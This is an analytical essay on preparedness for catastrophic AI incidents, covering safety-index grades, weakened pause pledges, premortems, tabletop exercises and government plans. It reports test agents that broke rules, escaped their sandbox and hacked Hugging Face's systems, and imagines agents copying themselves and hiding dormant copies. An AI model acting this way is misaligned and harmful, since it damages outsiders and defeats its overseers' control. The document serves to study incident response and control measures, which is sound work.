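| DeepSeek | No survey | No survey | No survey | No survey | No survey | F | F |
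| Mistral | No survey | No survey | No survey | No survey | No survey | F | F |

"Links only" means Anthropic referred the Institute to its published documents without saying which measures it had. "No answer" means a company returned the survey but left this question blank, and "no survey" means it returned nothing.

Only Z.ai, a Beijing developer, answered the emergency question in full, ticking every item. OpenAI replied in its own words that it could quickly withdraw or restrict models and that it had response leads, on-call staff and thresholds for escalating a problem. It did not mention drills or government contacts. Google DeepMind told the Institute that it had fully implemented its safety framework, the published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, but it left the emergency question blank.

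Z.ai received an F for existential safety despite its five ticks, and Anthropic led that category with only a D+. For this grade, the reviewers considered a company's strategy for controlling future systems, its monitoring of the models its staff use, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. Nearly all of this is prevention, so a company could do badly at it and still have a good duty roster. Z.ai's ticks also mean less than they seem to, because the company lets anyone download many of its models and cannot withdraw copies that others are running.

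The overall grades appear to support the idea that people who think the risk is low prepare less. The three best-graded companies are the ones whose chief executives signed the 2023 statement. Mistral, a French developer, came last, and the Institute found that its leaders consistently play down the danger and sometimes dismiss it. The exception is xAI, which failed despite Musk's high estimates.

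But the Institute's method produces part of this pattern. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so a company whose leaders play them down can lose marks however well it has prepared. The top three also have more money and more capable models than Mistral, so they would have more to prepare for and more to spend on it even if everyone's estimates were the same. Mistral told the news outlet Axios, for its article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the Index penalises companies that release their models openly, even though customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

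The Institute is not a neutral judge, because it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Axios points out that several of its reviewers, including Stuart Russell, share its concerns. Those concerns might explain why no company scored above a C+, but they are less likely to explain how the companies ranked against each other. The Institute also has to trust that what the companies report is accurate.

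Even if the reviewers were neutral, one complete answer out of nine would leave almost nothing to compare. A single survey also can't show what a company would do if its probability estimate changed and nothing else did.

A contingency plan must specify who can make decisions, so the reviewers' comments on that subject are more useful than the grades. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that assesses dangerous capabilities. The Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a model's release without the executives' agreement. Reviewers found no defined decision-maker at xAI. The companies also rarely set numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would oblige them to act.

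### Pledges to pause

Several developers once promised to stop work on a model if it came close to a specified level of danger. These if-then commitments mattered most in a race, when companies are most tempted to continue. The Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned them. Anthropic had promised to pause even if no other company did, but it now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

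Nothing suggests that these companies had come to think AI was safer, since their models were becoming more capable at the time. Competition is a better explanation, and an invented example shows how it works. Suppose a test suggests that a new model might cause the $100 billion failure, which a pause would prevent. The developer would bear 5% of the damage, or $5 billion. If pausing alone would cost it $1 billion in business lost to competitors, it would gain from pausing only if it put the chance of the failure above

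$1 billion / $5 billion = 20%.

If the developer's competitors paused too, and its own loss fell to $100 million, pausing would be worthwhile for it at any probability of catastrophe above 2%. A developer that put the probability at 10% would therefore pause with the others but not alone. For society, even the $1 billion pause is worth its cost if the probability is above 1%.

There is also a less selfish argument for waiting for the others, which is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead, the disaster may happen anyway, so the pause would save less than the example assumes. Reviewers were less ready than the companies to accept that developers face this problem. They thought Anthropic's retreat in particular had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

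Anthropic and OpenAI have each said that they want the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All three make this conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time and on terms that everyone could verify. Nobody has specified what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would judge, so the companies have expressed a willingness to pause but do not yet have a plan for it.

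### Preparing for the day after

Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe. The executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

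People with such expectations are not treating the risk as zero. They are much more pessimistic than the experts in the LEAP survey, whose median answers imply about a 15% chance before 2031. But the two groups may have different events in mind, because LEAP counted only events with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

Yet the planning is mainly about educating members of Congress. The executives expect a public and political revolt, and they want to influence the laws that politicians turn to afterwards. This contingency planning is meant to limit harm to the companies, and it would not help restore people's water supply.

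The incentive view predicts this, and even a very high estimate might not change it. Suppose the event does $10 billion in damage, and the hypothetical $10 million plan would prevent 5% of that. A developer that bears 5% of the damage would save $25 million, so the plan breaks even if that developer has a 40% chance each year of being responsible for such an event. If an executive puts the chance of a major event within a year at 60%, but five developers are equally likely to be responsible, the chance for each is only 12%, and the plan loses money. The political revolt, by contrast, would affect all five, whichever one caused the event.

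Curi's account relies largely on unnamed sources, and the companies may have practical response plans that her sources didn't describe. OpenAI told her that its teams prepare by discussing a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

### What happened when OpenAI's agents escaped

A real incident shows more about a company's readiness than a survey can. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's detailed technical report, published in August, and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) let readers follow the company's response almost day by day.

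| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents doing things that the test rules forbid |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace the cause and let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | Staff open a security incident after an internal service fails, then rebuild the service |
| 11 July | Agents first get into Hugging Face's working systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker |
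| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking them to the break-in, contacts Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
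| 29 July | OpenAI has found and shut down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents two weeks before they reached Hugging Face, when its monitoring raised an alert. The staff on duty saw the alert and found its cause, but they seem to have had no rule that such a discovery must stop the test.

The delay mattered because the agents worked quickly. Security specialist Jeff Brown notes in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that they went from one compromised machine at Hugging Face to high-level control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. An order to stop the test on 27 June would have prevented nearly all of Hugging Face's loss, but the order came on 20 July, nine days after the agents got in, and prevented very little of it.

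Hugging Face found the break-in with its own monitoring, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and found out only several days later (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Once OpenAI connected the attack to its models, it contacted Hugging Face the same day and told the public the next day.

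### Why nobody stopped the test

Stopping the test in June would have cost little, because an internal test has no customers to lose to a competitor. Suppose a day's pause would have cost $50,000 in idle computers and staff time, and an escape would do $100 million in damage (both figures are invented). The pause would be worth it for society if the chance of an escape were above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Even if OpenAI counted only a tenth of the damage as its own, the pause would be worth it for the company if the chance were above 0.5%.

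The staff may have thought the chance was lower than that, or not thought about it in these terms. OpenAI had designed the test environment to isolate the agents. The staff may have trusted that isolation enough to think an escape wasn't worth considering, much as American nuclear regulators stopped considering an overheated core once they were satisfied with the emergency cooling.

OpenAI also had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which its technical report mentions, and it had told the Future of Life Institute about its escalation thresholds and on-call staff. But the company concluded that the behaviour of AI agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents. Dealing with it can take several specialist teams, and the plan did not specify clearly enough which teams had to be involved or who could decide to stop the work.

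OpenAI seems to have been better prepared for failures that annoy its customers than for harm to outsiders, as the incentive view predicts. As an example of a successful rollback, it told the Institute that in 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI acknowledges that its internal tests did not use the powerful safeguards it normally applies to products. The survey asked about testing rollback on internal models as well, and OpenAI did not tick that box. The Institute had also recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before staff used them widely, rather than afterwards.

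However, it is easy to be unfair to the people on duty. Jake Williams, another IANS specialist, may be right to call the failure to add monitoring after the early signs "nothing short of negligence", but he, like TEPCO's critics, was judging after it was clear which warning had mattered.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is expanding the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and the most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. The main change is that OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company is also building a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the page. This applies Huw Price's principle of "big bang, low bar", because people who want to continue must now show that continuing is safe.

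Under the new rule, staff will pause some tests because of false alarms. Using the hypothetical figures above, 1,000 false alarms would cost $50 million, half as much as the one escape the rule might prevent. The rule would not be worthwhile for society if fewer than one in 2,000 alerts were real. It could also fail if tired staff got into the habit of declaring alerts false within half an hour.

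OpenAI is adding rules to its incident response plan that specify which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must respond, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. These parts of a contingency plan were missing in June. The company estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The staff might not have used that time well, since they had let the test continue after the June alert.

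The new rules came after an incident that changed both OpenAI's estimate and its incentives. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" showing that loss of control was possible with current models. According to Sabin, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI also paused some work and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Because its incentives changed too, the new rules are weaker evidence of the effect of a changed estimate than insurance purchases after a flood are.

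Other developers also had reason to learn from the incident. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### Government plans

If a developer failed to contain an incident, governments would have to deal with the consequences, but in 2025 Somani and colleagues found them poorly prepared to do so. Governments and developers had no clear threshold for an emergency response and no shared way of analysing loss of control, and they did not agree on its best warning signs. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments start by agreeing with developers on a definition of loss of control, and that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

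*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, has since defined a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and in doing so break their operator's limits. (The agencies write "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) The paper also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. What OpenAI's team noticed in May would probably have counted as one or the other.

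The agencies advise developers to run drills, build ways to stop agents quickly, score the severity of incidents and notify the government. But the advice is voluntary, and NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scoring as an area for future work. Two developers could therefore score the same incident differently, and there is no common threshold at which an incident becomes a national emergency. The guidance is also mainly for companies, so the government needs its own plan for responding when a developer reports an incident.

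The United States has not published a federal plan of that kind. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for adding AI to the government's existing incident response procedures. By May 2026, two officials at the standards agency NIST were still "Sketching the Problem Space", the subtitle of their *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). The cybersecurity agency CISA had gone further in one area. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises with companies and a playbook for sharing information. The exercises dealt with cyber incidents involving AI systems, which need not include a system acting against its operator's wishes.

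Low estimates do not seem to be the whole reason for the gap. In *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that dozens of current and former American officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more. Even spread over 50 years, 10% is about 0.2% a year. At that rate, the hypothetical $10 million plan breaks even against a loss of $100 billion, and losing control of AI could cost far more. But dozens of officials are a tiny part of the government, and those who worry may not be those who would have to write or fund a plan.

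The government may also have plans that it has not published. In August 2026 the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while members of Congress complained that its strategy was "ad-hoc" (Tucker 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Secrecy makes sense for some details, such as how to disable a particular system, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether a plan exists. Britain's supposed national plan for SARS may never have existed, which is a reason for suspicion.

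A government without a plan can still act in an emergency, but only with the powers it already has. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, within days of its release. The department used an export-control directive and cited national security. This shows that officials can move fast against a company that obeys, but export controls would be much less useful against a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, or against agents that had copied themselves to computers abroad.

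California and members of Congress have proposed new powers to order emergency shutdowns. None was law by 23 November 2026, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, which criticises the proposals for leaving the triggers undefined. Somani and colleagues had made much the same criticism of developers' safety frameworks more than a year earlier.

China has gone further in its written plans. Its national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI among the risks that officials should prepare for. The plan is a general framework for all emergencies, from earthquakes to epidemics, and leaves the details to more specific plans. Including AI makes it harder for officials to claim that no one is responsible for handling an AI emergency, but the plan does not tell engineers or local officials what to do during one.

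In Australia, the debate has been partly about who would be in charge during an AI emergency. The national crisis framework gives each of the main hazards a lead minister, and people who want the country to prepare argue that AI should have one too. Choosing a minister costs almost nothing, so doing so could be worthwhile even if the government thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

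In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares it to the hotlines that nuclear powers use. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a brief announcement, did not define an incident or say who would answer a call.

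The Hugging Face break-in shows how such a channel could be useful. For several days the victim knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese bank during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese officials might well have taken the break-in for an American attack. An early message that a company's test had gone wrong could have prevented retaliation. But the American government could have sent that message only if OpenAI had already worked out what its agents had done and told an official who knew whom to call in Beijing. In July, OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to link its agents to the attack.

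## Premortems and scenario exercises

Someone who thinks a disaster is too unlikely to plan for can usually still explain how it might have happened. Premortems and scenario exercises both make use of this. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and works out why. In a scenario exercise, participants make decisions in a crisis that the organisers describe to them. According to Kunreuther, people stop thinking about a small risk when they decide it is too unlikely to bother with. Both exercises skip that decision. A director who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.5% can keep that estimate and still spend an afternoon working out what the company would do.

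Probability estimates still affect which disasters an organisation chooses for its exercises. A board that drops every risk below 1% from its agenda won't schedule an exercise about any of them. The exercises are therefore more likely to counter neglect if an organisation holds them on fixed occasions, such as before each major model release, regardless of the ratings in its risk register.

### Klein's procedure

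People with doubts about a project often keep quiet while their colleagues are planning it. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem to get those doubts into the open by making them the task. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes these steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, team members work alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally think it impolitic to mention.
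4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the team keeps going round until the list is complete.
5. After the session, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military planners. A member who had said nothing during a long opening meeting said in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a much faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention.

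Klein leaves the solutions to the project manager, but contractors at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility, have the whole team propose a response to each risk. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper from a group of US Energy Department contractors, describes their version, which takes about three hours. They also suggest inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project, and having each team member put sticky notes on the three risks that worry them most.

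Safety engineers have long reasoned backwards in a similar way. In fault tree analysis, they start from a failure and deduce what could have caused it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this technique, among others, for AI.

### A premortem at an AI developer

Suppose a developer puts the chance of the $100 billion failure at 1% a year. It gathers 12 people, including the heads of research and security, a lawyer, two engineers who work night shifts and an outsider from an electricity company. The leader explains how the company tests its AI agents and then describes the failure. It is a year from now, and agents in one of these tests have copied themselves to rented cloud computers. The company took two days to notice and four more to stop them, and by then the agents had shut down payment systems in three countries.

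If the leader asks only why the incident happened, most of the answers will be about how the agents escaped, and the remedies will be preventive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) finds the same imbalance in research on loss of control, which deals almost exclusively with prevention. So the leader also asks why the company took six days to end the incident, and those answers lead to a contingency plan.

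| Why the response failed | What to do next time | Owner | Trigger | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The night engineer thought only a vice president could stop a test | Stop the test, then investigate | Engineer on duty | An agent contacts an outside computer without permission | Written authority and a 24-hour roster |
| The agents had disabled the network that carried the stop command | Cut the power to the test computers | Head of infrastructure | The stop command has not worked after ten minutes | A separate switch, tested every three months |
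| Nobody could reach the cloud company at the weekend | Have it suspend the rented computers | Head of security | Evidence of a copy outside the company | Emergency terms in contracts with cloud companies |
| Officials learned of the incident from the news | Call the national cybersecurity agency | Chief lawyer | Evidence of a copy outside the company | Two named officials and a draft message |
| Staff restarted the system and a hidden copy resumed work | Keep the system off until a search finds no copies | Head of research | Anyone asks for a restart | An outside team of investigators on call |

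The last row is based on Gruetzemacher's advice to eliminate the threat before relaxing containment, because a hostile AI system might leave dormant copies of itself behind. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on stock markets. The developer could automate the first row this way, so that the test stops even if the engineer is asleep.

The company could also add earlier triggers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. At level 1, signs of trouble have appeared only in research or controlled tests, while level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use. At level 2, a developer might put a second engineer on each shift.

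Governments could use a similar scenario. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests that officials imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers today, then work out who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers they would need to stop it.

### More reasons and less confidence

The best-known statistic about premortems is often misreported. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they considered that it might. Klein reported this as a 30% increase in the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". But as Collins points out in *The premortem*, the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. The extra reasons are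 useful only if some of them are worth acting on.

Asking people to imagine the worst case may produce as many ideas as a premortem. In an experiment at Michigan Technological University, 72 people reviewed a plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons for failure and solutions. In a later experiment with 82 people and a more complex plan, however, the premortem produced more reasons.

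The Savannah River contractors have the longest record of using premortems on real projects. In 39 premortems they identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each. Of the 425 risks that reached their project registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and the rest from later reviews. EFCOG concludes that premortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques, but the contractors had no control group, and whichever method a team uses first will find the obvious risks. The risks found in premortems were also about as likely to be serious as those found in later reviews.

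In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (2010), Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students use one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza epidemic. According to Collins, the premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

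In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar fall in confidence among 53 students judging a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and doing it in a group.

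A fall in confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. It could help a developer that trusts its safety tests so much that it has no plan for their failure. But a team can lose confidence in a plan without changing it.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports four studies of what people do after a premortem. The 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined a bad result and gave at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told which kind, or were not asked to imagine one. The premortem again reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also made people more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and it did not affect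 whether they acted to improve their results.

These people were working alone on personal tasks, so a company team might behave differently. If it behaved the same way, the developer's list would be mostly clever hackers, reckless competitors and slow regulators, and the team might never mention the missing night roster. The leader can guard against this by asking everyone for at least one reason that the company could have done something about.

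### Do the plans get better?

Two experiments did find that premortems led to better plans. In one, which Collins describes in detail, Gallop and Bischoff randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo and to recommend changes. Some teams used a premortem and others brainstormed.

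A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both original and plausible, and proposed more effective changes. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at finding risks that project had missed. However, the 101 participants made up only about 20 teams, and nobody carried out their plans.

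In the other experiment, reported in *Premortem light* (2016), 48 officer cadets at Michigan Tech planned and attempted six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the rest. With the premortem, teams made better plans and fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer overall.

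These results are encouraging, and the method takes only half a day. But the cadets faced the challenge minutes later and suffered the consequences of their own mistakes, whereas the failure an AI developer imagines may be decades away and would mostly harm other people. None of these experiments compared people who thought a failure unlikely with people who thought it probable, so they are only indirect evidence that premortems counteract neglect of small risks.

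### What AI crisis exercises have found

In a tabletop exercise, small groups work through a crisis under time pressure. Hospitals, disaster agencies and companies use these exercises. Borchers (2026) notes in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* that they are much easier to run than technical simulations and also suit people in less technical jobs.

Girven, who works on RAND's AI exercises, counted 52 sessions on nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions of one scenario. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. They first learned of a massive cyberattack whose source was unknown. In the second half, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had launched the attack and were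 spreading through computer systems around the world.

The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, so finding out quickly who was responsible became a priority. They also wanted a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, and they said that the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the means to carry it out.

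The players' request for a plan is not surprising, since one purpose of the sessions was to learn which plans they thought someone should write. The disagreement about whom to blame is more informative, because it identifies a decision that officials could prepare for. In a later RAND series, 119 participants in ten sessions responded to an AI-designed virus that had escaped by accident. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

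*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was.

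The government in the story had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. Acting against the company would mean admitting a mistake and accepting the economic cost, so officials had an incentive not to act even though the exercise left no doubt that the attacks would happen.

All these reports describe what participants said during the exercise, not whether they were better prepared afterwards. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on almost 200 hours of play over 43 games, but it collects the lessons the organisers learned. To measure an effect on preparedness, researchers would need to compare similar officials who did and did not take part, preferably by checking a year later which had a working plan.

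OpenAI's experience suggests that attending an exercise is not enough to prepare a company for an incident. In June 2024 its staff joined more than 50 experts in the first of CISA's AI exercises, a four-hour simulation of a security incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Two years later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's incident plan did not make clear who could stop a test. CISA did not disclose the simulated incident, which may have been quite different from the one at Hugging Face. The agency planned to test the resulting playbook in a second exercise, SecurityWeek reported.

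### The trouble with vivid stories

Imagining a disaster can make it seem more likely without providing any evidence that it is. Psychologists call this the explanation bias, and Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, review many demonstrations of it. In the first, from 1977, people read the case history of a psychiatric patient and explained why the patient might later have killed himself or given money to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but those who had explained it thought it more likely to happen. In another study, people who had been led to explain a theory remained more confident in it a week later.

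The bias could lead to overspending. Suppose a ministry thinks the $100 billion failure has a 1% chance each year, and an alarming exercise pushes its estimate to 5%. A plan that costs $200 million a year and would save $5 billion if the failure happened now looks worthwhile, because it appears to save an average of $250 million a year. If 1% was right, the plan saves an average of only $50 million a year, and the ministry wastes the other $150 million.

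A simple precaution is to write down the probability estimate before the exercise and base the budget on it, unless someone learns a fact that would change it. The exercise is meant to identify what a plan should contain, and a convincing scenario doesn't help estimate how likely that scenario is.

Hirt and Markman tested another remedy in three experiments, in which some participants explained one hypothetical outcome and others explained two. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias, even when it was not the opposite of the first, because people then considered further possibilities unprompted. The effect also depended on how plausible they found the alternative. An AI developer could therefore follow its escape scenario with one in which the agents try to escape and the existing safeguards stop them, if staff find the second scenario believable.

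Using several scenarios also helps keep planners from preparing only for the one they rehearsed. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by FEMA, the US emergency agency, involved terrorism, which skewed its list of what the country needed. They suggest that planners pick three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and write a scenario for each of the eight combinations. Planners would do this for each of four dangers, including loss of control and AI-assisted biological attacks, and then ask which government capabilities would help in each scenario.

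In a small trial, researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities. The ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. These results are very tentative, because the researchers did the ratings themselves and left out most of the capabilities. A cabinet can't rehearse all 32 scenarios, but officials could compare them on paper and rehearse the few that expose the worst gaps.

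### Who pays for the list

An exercise reduces the harm from a disaster only if somebody acts on its recommendations. After Exercise Alice, nobody filled in the column for who would carry out each action, and most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus had not been fully implemented when Covid-19 arrived.

Government officials may have reasons not to write the lessons down. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who favour premortems for American defence strategy, warn that leaks could undermine support for a strategy and that participants could use the exercise to water it down or delay it. They therefore ran their own premortems quietly, in a trusted group, without a written record. Miller had earlier led a team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts, and they say the team learned something new from every premortem. Secrecy may make people more candid about a strategy, but a contingency plan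 has to reach the people who would carry it out, such as an engineer on the night shift.

The AI developer could keep its list of reasons private and still share the table of owners, triggers and resources with its staff. Somebody who controls the budget should accept or refuse each row in person before the session ends. Otherwise the head of security may be responsible for a task without the money to do it, and the company may wrongly believe it has a plan.

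Even a sincere budget holder might refuse to fund some of the measures in the table. Suppose that together they cost and save as much as the $10 million plan in earlier sections. At a 1% annual risk, they save society $50 million a year on average, but they save a developer that bears 5% of the loss only $2.5 million. If the roster, the written authority and the list of officials cost $1 million a year and provide half of the benefit, they save the developer $1.25 million, so it should pay for them. The separate switch, the cloud contracts and the outside investigators would save the developer the same amount but cost $9 million a year, so it would refuse them, although they would save society $25 million a year.

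## Mandatory contingency plans

The developer in the last example refused to pay for measures that would mostly benefit other people. A law could change that decision, but a more imaginative premortem would not. If every large developer must have a working plan, the decision to plan no longer depends on how likely a board thinks a catastrophe is or how much of the damage the company would bear.

A planning law can also penalize a developer sooner than liability can. A developer with no plan can be fined in an ordinary year, while it still has money, so the law can influence even a developer that a disaster would bankrupt.

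Lawmakers and regulators still have to judge which failures deserve a plan, and they too can neglect a small risk. Japan's nuclear regulator excused power companies from planning for a long blackout. A company can also satisfy the law with a bad plan, as the oil industry did in the Gulf of Mexico.

### BP's plan for an oil spill

In 1990, a year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. It required offshore oil companies to plan for a worst-case spill, name someone with full authority to start the clean-up, secure crews and equipment by contract, and describe their training and unannounced drills. A company that did all this well would have a good contingency plan.

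BP had a 582-page spill response plan for the Gulf and a 52-page plan for the Deepwater Horizon rig when its Macondo well blew out on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. The Associated Press' *AP IMPACT* found that the plans listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005, gave wrong telephone numbers for other specialists, and included walruses among the local animals. Federal officials had approved the plans the year before, according to the AP analysis quoted in *Don't Try Contacting BP's Wildlife Expert* (Harper's, 2010).

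Other companies' plans were no better. According to SEJ's *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place*, one small Texas subcontractor had written the plans of five major oil companies, and four of those plans mentioned walruses. Holan (2010) confirmed in *Clean-up plans for oil spills make interesting reading* that Exxon Mobil's plan had 40 pages on dealing with the media and nine on removing oil.

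BP's figures were a more serious problem than the famous walruses. BP had considered a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, nearly three times the actual flow, and claimed it could recover almost 500,000 barrels a day. The well released about 4.9 million barrels in 87 days, according to National Geographic (2011). At the claimed rate, BP could have collected all of it in ten days. Government scientists later estimated that skimming boats had recovered about 3%, or roughly 147,000 barrels.

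BP had considered a worst case larger than the real disaster but greatly overstated its ability to cope with it. Someone who treats small probabilities as zero might have left the worst case out.

A low estimate did reduce planning for the well itself. In its 2009 drilling application, BP told the government that a spill was unlikely and was not expected to cause significant harm, given the well's distance from shore and the company's ability to respond. Regulators did not require BP to describe a possible blowout there. BP's regional plan did not cover a failure of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Remember the Gulf Walrus! One Big Lesson from the BP Oil Spill*.

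The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed to investigate, concluded that better management could have prevented the blowout and that neither the industry nor the government was ready for a spill in such deep water. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft working paper by the commission's staff, calls the effort to stop the flow unprecedented. The commission also found that the government was unprepared to use chemical dispersants on such a large spill, although the government's own national plan expressly required planning for them (Oil Change International's *Spill panel slams White House; warns over Arctic drilling*). According to *Contingency Planning – Lessons Learned*, a legal commentary, the rig's crew had held regular fire drills, which probably saved lives, but nobody seems to have run a full-scale test of the plans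 for a worst-case spill.

Weak liability does not easily explain the poor planning, because BP eventually put its own costs at about $65 billion. In July 2010 four other oil companies committed $1 billion to equipment for capping and containing deepwater blowouts. Suppose such equipment costs $100 million a year and would have halved BP's loss. It would break even for BP alone at

$100 million / $32.5 billion ≈ 0.3% a year,

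or one such blowout in 325 years. If several companies shared the equipment, each could justify its part of the cost at a much lower risk. BP's managers may have believed the risk was lower still, or may never have done the calculation.

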